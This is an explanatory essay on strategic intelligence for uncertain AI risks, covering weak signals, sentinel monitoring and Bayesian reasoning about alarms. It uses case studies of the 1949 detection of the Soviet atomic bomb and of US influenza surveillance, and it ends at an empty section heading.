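# Strategic intelligence for AI risks with uncertain timelines: sentinel monitoring and the detection of weak signals

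## What strategic intelligence, weak signals and sentinel monitoring are

Strategic intelligence is evidence collected and interpreted to inform large, long-range decisions, such as whether to regulate a new industry or prepare against a new weapon. It matters most for technologies that may change societies greatly in ways and at times that nobody can predict. A government that waits for proof of harm may act too late to prevent it, but one that acts on the first hint may block something useful or spend heavily against a danger that never comes. Strategic intelligence can give governments better evidence for this decision while they still have several options, though it cannot remove the trade-off.

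### Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments usually assess a danger by estimating how likely it is and how severe it would be. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) distinguish risk, where both estimates are reliable, from uncertainty, where at least one is not. House fires are a risk in this sense, since insurers have long records of claims. AI-assisted hacking is still largely uncertain. Researchers know that advanced AI systems can help with some hacking tasks, but they cannot say how much more frequent or severe attacks across an economy will become. The historical record is short, the systems change quickly, and controlled tests do not always predict how they will behave in use.

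In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those effects are now obvious, but change is hard because so many other technologies have grown up around the car.

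Negligence is not the only reason people wait to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Those same steps also make the technology hard to change, so evidence of its effects tends to appear as it becomes locked in.

Collingridge thought that attempts to escape the dilemma by better prediction were doomed. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility, and to keep other options open. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing about a technology's harms cannot tell how much corrigibility to buy or whether the mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy also doubts that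 ignorance is usually so complete. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could say about cars in general. On this view, most technologies fall between the two halves of the dilemma, where partial prediction is possible. This seems right, and it justifies spending money on monitoring, because a little early knowledge can show where flexibility is worth the expense.

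For AI, Régis and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late to prevent harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but they trace part of the problem to a different cause: the companies building AI know more about it than the governments overseeing it. Disclosure or outside testing might close that gap, but time alone will not. Meanwhile, AI is becoming entrenched, with the share of firms using it in OECD countries rising from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Régis and colleagues' advice leans towards resilience, meaning a society that can absorb harms it failed to predict.

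### Two traditions

The older tradition of strategic intelligence is in national security. It mainly concerns rivals who may attack or reveal a new weapon, and who have strong reasons to hide their preparations. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, describes a chain in which people collect information, interpret it and present it to decision-makers, who may then act correctly, act wrongly or do nothing. A warning can fail at any of these steps. The chain is not meant to predict specific events. Analysts attach a level of confidence to their judgement, and only the highest level counts as unambiguous warning. Analysts often cannot provide that level of confidence, even if decision-makers wait for it.

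In technology policy, strategic intelligence usually concerns a technology and its effects on society rather than an enemy. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) defines it as usable knowledge about the impacts of science and technology and how they might develop. The chapter presents this knowledge as a way to navigate the Collingridge dilemma. According to the chapter, predicting one particular path for a technology is often impossible, but exploring several possible paths can still create policy options.

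The OECD's list of tools varies from one document to the next. An OECD statement to a United Nations panel (2024) names benchmarking, forecasting and modelling, foresight, technology assessment, consultation with interested groups, and monitoring and evaluation. A later OECD primer, Robinson and Doherty (2025), *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance*, settles on five, which SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* summarises:

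- horizon scanning, a search for early signals of developments that could have a large impact;
- strategic foresight, which maps alternative futures so that policies can be designed to survive several of them;
- technology assessment by experts, who study what a technology could do and what would follow for society;
- participatory technology assessment, which brings citizens into that study;
- text mining, the automated search for patterns in scientific articles and patents.

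The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that governments first scan for weak signals, then diagnose how much concern a technology deserves and whether the time is right to intervene, and only then appraise it in detail with a wider group of experts and the public. Doing a quick, shallow search before a detailed study makes sense when most of what the search finds will turn out not to matter.

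Strategic intelligence on AI draws on both traditions. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies the OECD's approach to AI and calls strategic intelligence crucial for technologies with potentially high impacts but uncertain timelines and pathways. But much of the relevant evidence is held by companies and rival states that do not publish everything they know, a problem that intelligence agencies have more experience with than science ministries do.

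### Signals, noise and graded responses

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the standard study of missed warning, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examines the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. She distinguishes signals, the evidence that points to what is coming, from noise, the mass of evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. American agencies held many of the relevant signals. According to the publisher's account of the book, some were lost among signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes that the Panama Canal and the Philippines also looked like possible targets, and that earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert.

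The distinction is much easier to draw in retrospect. After the event, Wohlstetter wrote, "signal is always crystal clear", because the disaster has shown which evidence mattered. Beforehand the same evidence is "pregnant with conflicting meanings". A reviewer who lists only the warnings that came true will therefore make almost any failure look inexcusable. A fair review would also count the equally alarming reports that analysts had at the time and that came to nothing, but post-mortems rarely do this. The book's foreword describes a different problem, a "poverty of expectations", in which analysts keep watching for dangers that are "familiar rather than likely". Sorting the evidence better would not solve this problem, because analysts will not look for a signal of something they have not imagined.

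H. Igor Ansoff, one of the founders of strategic management, brought weak signals into business planning. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) observed that most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which had been a common explanation for corporate surprises in the 1950s and 1960s. These systems needed well-defined inputs, and by the time a threat was that well defined, firms had little time left to respond.

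Ansoff proposed matching the strength of the response to the strength of the signal. Managers may at first sense only that a threat is coming, then learn where it will come from, then what shape it will take, and only later which response would work and what it would achieve. A vague signal justifies awareness, which means watching more closely and studying one's own weak points. A clearer signal justifies flexibility, and a concrete one justifies direct action. For example, a manufacturer uneasy about oil supplies might begin by working out how much oil each plant burns. If it came to worry about one region in particular, it could contract with a second supplier and buy boilers that run on two fuels. It would convert its plants only once an embargo looked likely.

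This softens the choice between acting too early and acting too late. The early steps take few resources and are mostly reversible, so a false alarm does limited damage, and they shorten the time that later steps will need. But somebody has to take the faint signal seriously enough to begin. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023), in *Building Hyper-Awareness*, report that many organisations scan for weak signals but that most then dismiss them as anomalies, chiefly because they have poor ways of amplifying what they find. A graded response is also limited because some precautions cannot be divided into small steps, and some dangers become real faster than an organisation can escalate its response.

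### What counts as a technological surprise

A warning system needs some idea of what to warn about. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, written for the Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) define a strategic technological surprise as a technology-related development that unexpectedly invalidates "core planning assumptions", alters a strategic domain, and so requires a major response. The development must surprise decision-makers responsible for policy, so one that specialists have followed for years can still qualify. They admit that requiring a major response makes the label somewhat discretionary, because policymakers decide what gets one. A count of past surprises therefore depends partly on how policymakers reacted, which makes it an unreliable basis for estimating how often such developments occur.

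They sort surprises by the point in a technology's life at which they occur.

**Emergence** is the rare case where a discovery overturns accepted science. Prions, infectious agents identified in 1982 that contain no DNA or RNA, eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. Cold fusion would have been a far bigger surprise if it had worked, and its failure shows how hard it is to tell a breakthrough from an error when it is first announced.

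**Timing** covers developments that people expected, but not so soon. The first Soviet atomic bomb is the leading example.

**Application** means an unplanned use of something that already exists. Manufacturers designed small quadcopter drones for photographers and hobbyists. Soldiers in Ukraine used them to spot targets for artillery and drop grenades, and armies had to rethink their tactics.

**Diffusion** is how fast and how widely a technology is adopted. Electric light took almost 70 years from Edison's bulb to reach most American households, while smartphones and AI language models spread much faster than the rules and habits that might have governed them.

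A technology's later effects can take decades to appear, and they often appear outside the field it was built for. Asbestos, for example, was an excellent industrial material that turned out to cause cancer.

Langan Riekhof and Lin add a category for effects that compound when several technologies combine, as when personal computers and smartphones turned a network for linking mainframes into part of everyday life. They think the greatest danger may come from unplanned applications and long-term effects, more than from failing to forecast particular inventions. If so, watching laboratories might reveal discoveries but will not be enough, because evidence of new uses has to come from users.

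### Where to look, and how often

Horizon scanning is a systematic search of many sources for developments that are not yet on decision-makers' agendas. It is suited to finding possibilities that nobody has thought of. Governments do a great deal of it. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, and reports that early signals are difficult to interpret. Langan Riekhof and Lin likewise see plenty of raw warning in academic papers, patents and commercial activity, and think the problem is working out which developments will matter.

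In sentinel monitoring, observers choose a few points where a change should show early and watch them closely and continuously, instead of trying to watch everything. For example, a few medical practices that report every flu-like illness each week form a sentinel system. Because the same points report in the same way each time, observers learn what a normal week looks like and can recognise an abnormal one. The system doesn't detect changes elsewhere, so somebody must know in advance roughly where the change will show. Sentinel systems therefore depend on indicators, which are events or measurements named beforehand as signs of a particular outcome.

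Perset and colleagues use "sentinel monitoring" more loosely, for scanning news, social media and research articles for weak signals, which is closer to horizon scanning. A broad scan can find unexpected things, but analysts seldom know its rate of false alarms, whereas they can count the false alarms from a fixed sentinel point.

Real-time monitoring, which can be broad or narrow, means collecting and reading data within minutes to weeks of the events they record. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in November 2023, uses machine-learning models to find and classify reports of AI incidents in the world's news media. Perset and colleagues give it as an example of both sentinel and real-time monitoring, but say its reliance on the media probably makes its coverage incomplete and unrepresentative. Updating it more often would not help it detect harms that journalists never hear about,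 and reading a poor source quickly can simply produce errors sooner. Speed is useful only to the extent that it adds lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the event.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a dangerous development has a base rate of 1 in 200, meaning that it is under way in 1 of every 200 periods, whether a period is a month or a year. A detector sounds an alarm in 90% of the periods when the development is under way and in 5% of the periods when it is not. If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that the development is under way?

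After one alarm, the probability that the development is occurring is about 8%, far lower than most people first guess. Suppose the development occurs in 100 of 20,000 periods, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also gives 995 false alarms in the other 19,900 periods, so only 90 of the 1,085 alarms are genuine. The detector is fairly accurate, but the development is so rare that most alarms come from the far more numerous quiet periods.

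Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer more quickly. An alarm is 18 times as likely when the development is under way as when it is not (90% divided by 5%), so each alarm multiplies the odds by 18:

- before any alarm, the odds are 1 to 199, or 0.5%;
- after one alarm, they are 18 to 199, or about 8%;
- after a second, independent alarm, they are 324 to 199, or about 62%.

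Silence is also evidence: if the detector stays quiet, the probability falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%. But that holds only if the detector would normally have sounded, and an unusual silence can raise the probability instead. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) applied Bayesian reasoning to Pearl Harbor in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread at the time.

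Whether 8% is enough to act on depends on how the cost of a precaution compares with the loss it would avert. If the precaution costs C, the loss is L, and the probability that the development is under way is p, then doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C ÷ L. If it costs one twentieth of the loss, the threshold is 5%, and the first alarm justifies acting even though it is probably false. If it costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%, and the first alarm is not enough. Blum and Paté-Cornell reached a similar conclusion about 1941. They found that the probabilities of the various possible attacks were fairly low, but that the consequences were serious enough for this kind of reasoning to have possibly helped decision-makers.

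The rule so far compares acting now with not acting at all. Often the analyst can also wait for more evidence, and the analyst in Blum and Paté-Cornell's model reconsiders that option in every period. The table below gives the total loss under four policies over the 20,000 periods, counting 1 for each precaution and 20 for each development that causes harm. It assumes that a precaution always works and that consulting a second, independent detector adds nothing to the loss.

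| Policy | Precautions taken | Harms suffered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Always act | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Act on the first alarm | 1,085 | 10 | 1,285 |
| Act only if a second detector agrees | about 131 | 19 | about 511 |

Waiting for confirmation is by far the cheapest policy here, even though it lets through nearly twice as many harms as acting on the first alarm. But this advantage depends on the second reading arriving while the precaution can still work. If it arrives too late, the choice is between the first and third rows, and acting on the first alarm is better. This is why Blum and Paté-Cornell include the lead time for each response in their model's inputs. Their model is for attacks that may be imminent, but lead time also matters for slower responses, such as a law that takes two years to pass.

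For a new technology, the base rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, one alarm would mean a probability of about 1%; if it were 1 in 20, about 49%. Nobody can settle the rate by argument when the event has never happened, but the decision does not need an exact figure. If the threshold for acting is 5%, the first alarm justifies acting at any base rate above roughly 1 in 340. People who disagree by a factor of ten about the danger may therefore still agree about what to do, and if they don't, they can use the calculation to find the assumption they disagree about.

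Multiplying the odds by 18 for each new alarm is valid only if the detectors err independently, so that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from another no more likely. If two detectors rely partly on the same informant or dataset, the second may repeat the first's errors. If it does so half the time, it will confirm about 498 of the 995 false alarms, whereas an independent detector would confirm about 50. The probability after two alarms is then about 14%, not 62%. If the second alarm merely copies the first, as when two newspapers print the same briefing, the probability stays at 8%.

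Blum and Paté-Cornell deal with this by treating each source's credibility as one unknown shared by all its signals. Ten reports from one informant then gain or lose credibility together, depending on whether the informant is reliable. An analyst without their software can still trace each report to its origin and count the origins instead of the reports.

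## The first Soviet atomic bomb: a wrong forecast and a working detector

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. American intelligence analysts had thought that a Soviet bomb would most probably appear in mid-1953, nearly four years later than it did. But the US Air Force had evidence of the test five days afterward, because its planes were carrying paper filters through the air downwind of Asia. The forecast and the detection came from different people using different methods.

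### What the analysts predicted

The best-known forecast, one of a series, is *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Hillenkoetter, 1948), a memorandum that the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent to President Truman on July 6, 1948. He judged it "remotely possible" that the Soviets would complete a bomb by mid-1950, but gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The table draws on *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) and on a collection of declassified documents at the National Security Archive, edited by Burr (2009).

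| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 15, 1947 | 1951 ("almost certain") | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 6, 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1, 1949 | mid-1950, or mid-1951 by one production route | mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| September 20, 1949 | | mid-1953 |

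The analysts wrote the last of these three weeks after the test, while other officials were confirming it.

Later accounts disagree about the size of the error, partly because the July 1948 memorandum gave two dates, mid-1950 as the earliest and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test came about ten months before the first and three years and ten months before the second. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the CIA had been wrong by "a few months", counting from mid-1950. The committee's chairman read out the mid-1953 date. Langan Riekhof and Lin, who use the case as an example of a surprise of timing, put the test at least five years ahead of the estimates, but the July 1948 memorandum they cite does not support that figure.

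The ten-month error in the earliest possible date is arguably the more serious one, because such a date should almost never be wrong, while a most probable date can miss by years if the range around it is wide. The analysts were even trying to be cautious. R. Gordon Arneson explained in a State Department note that they assumed the Soviets would solve their problems reasonably quickly because the military planners who used the estimates gave priority to being safe.

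The forecasters also seldom defined what they were predicting. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that having a bomb could mean a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Hillenkoetter's July memorandum gave two dates for the completion of a bomb, and a CIA memorandum that September gave the same two dates for the first explosion. Many people outside the CIA said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was "five years" away, and were still saying so in 1949.

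### Uranium, calcium and spies

Soviet secrecy left the analysts with little direct evidence. The CIA's nuclear specialists had hoped to follow Soviet work through scientific papers, but by March 1948 the agency's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union. The analysts instead based their estimates on uranium supply and industrial capacity, and used the American wartime project to judge how long each step should take.

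The uranium figure, which seemed the firmest of these, was unreliable because hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, when it had few uses beyond yellow pigment. Britain and the United States controlled 97% of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, and prewar geological surveys showed only poor ore in the Soviet Union. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them.

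The analysts did have indirect evidence. A chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no non-nuclear use in such quantities, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. In June 1947 the analysts accepted that the calcium was evidence of two large reactors, but they concluded that the project was going badly because the known uranium reserves could not support it.

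Later that year, shipping papers showed that the calcium was going to a uranium plant near Moscow, and CIA tests confirmed that it was suitable for uranium production. The estimates still did not change. The June report that Steury quotes shows that the analysts considered the calcium but discounted it because of the geology, although Burr writes that they failed to consider it. They treated an uncertain estimate as fact and used it to explain away the evidence against it.

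Until at least 1950, the analysts also believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American bomb project. Burr estimates that the spying saved them a year or two. Taking two years off the forecast of mid-1953 gives mid-1951, so this mistake explains only part of the forecast's error.

By July 1949 the analysts had better evidence, but it pointed to the wrong route to a bomb. Arneson wrote that reliable intelligence had confirmed earlier educated guesses that the Soviets had a large programme to make heavy water. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite, and the heavy-water route could not yield a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite, though he would not rule it out. The Soviets had in fact chosen graphite, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy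 Water Project* recounts. The lack of rumours was weak evidence, because the CIA had no agents inside the country who might have heard them.

Some people with less access to secrets did better. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that the Soviets would need five years to build a bomb, which meant 1951. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in 1945 that it would probably take them 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Gordin argues that Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and thought little of Soviet industry, but did not allow for Stalin's ability to seize factories from occupied Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. The obstacles Groves had in mind did slow the project, so it is hard to credit the physicists with understanding it better, even though they were closer to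 the right date.

### A detector that experts doubted

Lewis Strauss, a former banker on the new Atomic Energy Commission, was more interested in how anyone would know the Soviets had tested a bomb than in when they would test one. In April 1947 he wrote that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to find out. When he told the Navy Secretary, James Forrestal, that nobody was doing this, Forrestal replied, "Hell! We must be doing it!" Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* gives Strauss most of the credit. But Northrup and Rock, in an insiders' account for the CIA's journal, trace the proposal to September 1946, and a government committee had begun to form before Strauss wrote.

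That committee's report, the Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), proposed a three-part plan. Listening posts and seismographs would locate large explosions, planes and ships would collect samples of air and water, and chemists would establish whether an explosion had been atomic. The committee expected the full network to take about two years, but urged that sampling flights start at once because nobody could recognise a bomb's debris without first knowing the normal radioactivity of the air. It also wanted a single organisation in charge, and in September 1947 General Eisenhower, the Army chief of staff, gave the job to the air force.

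The committee believed that suitable instruments were available "actually or potentially". In December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" about this. Oppenheimer thought that a bomb exploded high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to collect. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist at Tracerlab, a small instrument firm, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense as it cooled and form particles large enough to collect.

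The United States was about to test bombs at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, so the Air Force could settle the question by experiment. Its planes picked up usable debris thousands of miles away, including tiny metal spheres of the kind Henriques had predicted. The seismic and acoustic methods gave disappointing results.

The programme still struggled to get funding. The Pentagon's research board, whose atomic committee Oppenheimer chaired, agreed to pay only for work on debris and on distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. The detection office's request fell from $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million. The sceptics had reason to doubt the other methods, since neither sound nor seismic waves helped to identify the Soviet test.

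### How a paper filter can date an explosion

By spring 1949, converted B-29 bombers were routinely flying from Alaska to Japan and to the North Pole. Every three hours the crew, who did not know the purpose, put a new sheet of filter paper into a sampler on the outside of the plane. After landing, technicians checked the sheets with a Geiger counter. Any sheet above 100 counts per minute triggered an alert. On August 1, 1949, the office lowered the threshold to 50, based on what it had learned about normal readings.

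The system gave 111 alerts before September 1949, all of them false alarms. Northrup and Rock list volcanoes, earthquakes and ordinary variation in background radioactivity as causes. Some B-29s that had been contaminated by flying close to the American tests also brought back radioactive filters, which added to the confusion until somebody worked out why.

The staff treated every alert as a possible Soviet test and tried to rule it out with further measurements. Each radioactive isotope decays at its own fixed rate, so repeated readings of a sheet show what kind of material is on it. If a sheet still looked suspicious, the office sent it to Tracerlab in California for chemical analysis.

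The chemists were looking for fission products, the fragments left when atoms of uranium or plutonium split. A bomb creates them all at once in known proportions, after which they decay at different rates. For example, molybdenum-99 loses half its activity every 2.75 days and barium-140 every 12.75 days. After t days, the ratio of molybdenum to barium activity is

starting ratio × 2^(t/12.75 − t/2.75).

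After 11 days, about a sixteenth of the molybdenum and just over half of the barium remain, so the ratio of molybdenum to barium is about a ninth of its starting value. An analyst who measures that ratio can infer that the atoms split 11 days earlier. Tracerlab's chemists did this kind of calculation for several isotopes and called the results "radioactive birthdays". If the birthdays all matched, the material came from an explosion. A reactor makes fission products over weeks or months, so their birthdays would differ.

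Only one of the first 112 alerts was genuine. The office could tolerate so many false alarms because each required only some extra measurements, and because the follow-up tests were much more reliable than the alerts. It could also wait for the test results. By the time of a real alert the bomb had already exploded, so two weeks of analysis did not reduce anyone's chance of preventing it.

### From August 29 to September 23

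The 112th alert came on Saturday, September 3. A plane flying from Japan to Alaska had brought back a sheet that measured 85 counts per minute, too low to trigger an alert under the threshold used until August. A second sheet from the same flight measured 153, which would have triggered an alert even under the old threshold. Over the holiday weekend, the staff in Washington plotted the decay readings as they arrived and grew more certain that they were seeing fresh fission products. A classified chart left in the room from Friday's briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test.

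The Air Force then made 92 special flights between September 3 and 16 and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which measured above 1,000 counts per minute. American officials also warned the British that contaminated air would pass north of Scotland. Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until September 14 and might have missed the contaminated air.

On September 9 Hillenkoetter told Truman about the readings. Hillenkoetter's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. The fission products' matching dates of origin made the last three hard to believe. Finding both plutonium and uranium-238 suggested a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, much like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight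 Greenwich time on August 29, about an hour from the actual time, according to Invention & Technology.

The Navy had its own detector. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, describes how they and their colleagues collected rain from clean aluminium roofs in Washington and Alaska, then used a water-purification chemical to settle out the radioactive particles. Their samples showed that the fission had occurred no earlier than about August 24. They had asked for $80,000 to build a network, compared with the Air Force's $32 million for aircraft. The Air Force objected that rain might not fall when it was needed. The three reply that it always did, though they are defending their own system.

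The Navy collected rain and the British flew their own planes, so a contaminated B-29 or a bad batch of filters could not have misled everyone. Los Alamos also confirmed the result, but its check was less independent because it analysed Air Force samples and the head of its radiochemistry group had earlier helped Tracerlab improve its methods.

John Manley, a senior scientist at the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that 95% of the experts analysing the data were convinced by September 14. Two days later the Pentagon's research board, acting on an earlier review, ordered the detection office to stop spending. Officials had to ask the board's chairman to reverse the order while the debris was still in the laboratory. A panel under Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, then examined the evidence, judged other explanations unlikely and concluded that the Soviets had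 exploded a bomb.

Truman heard the conclusion on September 20. According to RallyPoint's *Truman reveals Soviet Union is now a nuclear power*, he doubted the finding and told advisers to recheck the data. The same article wrongly says that the test was underground and that seismographs detected it, so it is weak evidence about what Truman thought. The caution of other officials is better documented. On September 23, some of them recommended waiting a few days for a fuller analysis. During their meeting, they learned by telephone that a rumour of the test was about to reach the newspapers, and the White House released the statement at once. It referred to "an atomic explosion" and did not mention a bomb. Truman added that the government had always taken the probability of such a development into account (Truman Library, 1949).

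### What the detection changed

The Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own weapons programme, and they did not know that anyone could detect the test. The announcement had the effect they feared. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) wrote that the debate over a hydrogen bomb began with a memorandum he sent to his fellow commissioners after the announcement. Early in 1950, Truman directed the commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Invention & Technology). Other events, including the communist victory in China, pushed in the same direction. The test also helped prompt NSC 68, the April 1950 report that called for a huge increase in military spending.

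American officials read forecasts of a Soviet bomb for three years without making that decision, then made it within months of getting proof. This is some evidence that governments act more readily on certainty than on probability. But officials may also have waited because, according to the forecasts, they probably had until 1953.

One senator called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". When the government broke up the CIA's estimating office in late 1950, it was the most prominent of the specific failures people cited.

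### Certainty without lead time

The detector was designed to detect a test after it happened, so it gave no advance warning of the first one, but it did provide some lead time before the Soviet Union had a substantial arsenal. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The debris could not show how many bombs existed, so forecasters still had to estimate the number. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already bomb the American Northwest, a claim that Burr says had little to do with the facts.

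Detection worked because a bomb exploded in the open air always leaves debris, which the wind carries to places where other countries can collect it. After the 1963 test ban treaty, tests moved underground and airborne filters became much less useful.

The analysts also knew what the debris should look like, because the United States had exploded its own bombs and had used the Eniwetok tests as a rehearsal. Prior knowledge mattered for the acoustic records too, where nobody found the Soviet test at first. Analysts found faint traces at two stations only when they rechecked the records knowing roughly when and where the explosion had happened. Analysts watching for a technology that nobody has yet built would have no rehearsal and no sample to compare against.

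Finally, someone was funding continuous monitoring, with a measured baseline, before there was anything to detect. This meant that finding nothing was informative too. In July 1948 a Navy chemist sampled pond water in the Aleutians and at Kodiak and found no fission products, which Friedman and colleagues took to mean that the Soviets had exploded no bomb in the air for several years. After Truman's announcement the Soviets tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947, a claim that a government without a detector would have struggled to judge.

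The forecast could have been better even with the evidence available. The analysts could have treated the uranium surveys as a minimum and asked what reserves the calcium shipments implied. They could also have put a number on "remotely possible", which would have helped planners decide whether to prepare for a Soviet bomb in 1950. More attention would have helped too, since none of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's estimating office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a later study by RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, which used mostly non-secret sources to show that Soviet atomic work had begun during the war. The RAND researchers already knew the outcome, which made it much easier to choose sources, but an earlier starting date would have undermined any timetable that began in 1945.

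These corrections would probably have moved the estimate closer to 1950 without producing a specific date. More precise forecasts are possible in favourable conditions. Gordin notes that in 1964 the United States announced China's first test a few weeks before it happened.

The forecast may even have endangered the detector, because it was harder to justify spending money on monitoring for a bomb that was expected to be years away. One agency's director of intelligence complained that the December 1947 estimate would lull its readers into a false sense of security. The detection committee had said in June 1947 that its network would take two years to build, and the test came two years and two months after that. If the planners had aimed to be ready by mid-1950, the earliest date in Hillenkoetter's memorandum, they would have missed the test.

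## Influenza surveillance and the failure of Google Flu Trends

Influenza returns every winter, so the people who monitor it can test their methods against a new epidemic each year, whereas the Americans who built the bomb detector had only one rehearsal. Flu monitoring is now the most developed form of sentinel monitoring, and researchers can use its long record to measure how far off Google was when it tried to produce the same figures faster from internet searches.

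### A network of ordinary clinics

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs ILINet, a network of about 4,000 outpatient providers covering every state. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, each provider reports weekly how many patients it saw in total and how many in each age group had influenza-like illness, defined as a temperature of at least 100°F with a cough or a sore throat. This definition requires no laboratory test, so clinics can report cases quickly and cheaply.

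CDC tracks the share of visits that are for flu-like illness because the number of ill patients would rise whenever more clinics started reporting. But the share can also rise because total visits fall. In CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet* (2025–26), the share rose from 2.5% to 3.1% in the last week of November 2025. Visits for flu-like illness rose only 6% that week, while total visits fell 14%, probably because people put off routine appointments during Thanksgiving week. If total visits had held steady, the share would have been about 2.65%.

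A good sentinel site sees patients who resemble the wider population and reports the same way for years. It also helps if the site is large. A clinic with 500 visits a week and a true rate of 3% could easily report anything from 1.5% to 4.5% by chance. ILINet's total of about 2.6 million visits a week makes this error negligible, but a large total doesn't correct a bias that many sites share.

ILINet's providers range from small practices to large electronic networks and are not a random sample. To correct for this, CDC weights each state's figure by population and adjusts local baselines every week for which clinics reported, since a children's clinic normally sees more fevers than a family practice. CDC warns that the data may still over-represent some groups.

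Other systems cover what ILINet does not:

| System | Coverage | Speed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINet | about 4,000 outpatient providers | published six days after the week ends | symptoms |
| Emergency departments | about 83% of US departments | often within 24 hours | diagnoses |
| Laboratories | about 400 | weekly | positive tests |
| FluSurv-NET | counties with about 10% of the population | weekly | hospital patients with confirmed flu |

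None of these systems counts people who stay at home. ILINet also counts people with other infections that cause the same symptoms, and Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) caution in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that trends in flu-like illness do not necessarily match trends in actual influenza infections. CDC therefore reads the clinic data alongside the laboratory results. Coverage is incomplete, but CDC can compare the figures from one week to the next and knows roughly what is wrong with them.

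### Setting the threshold

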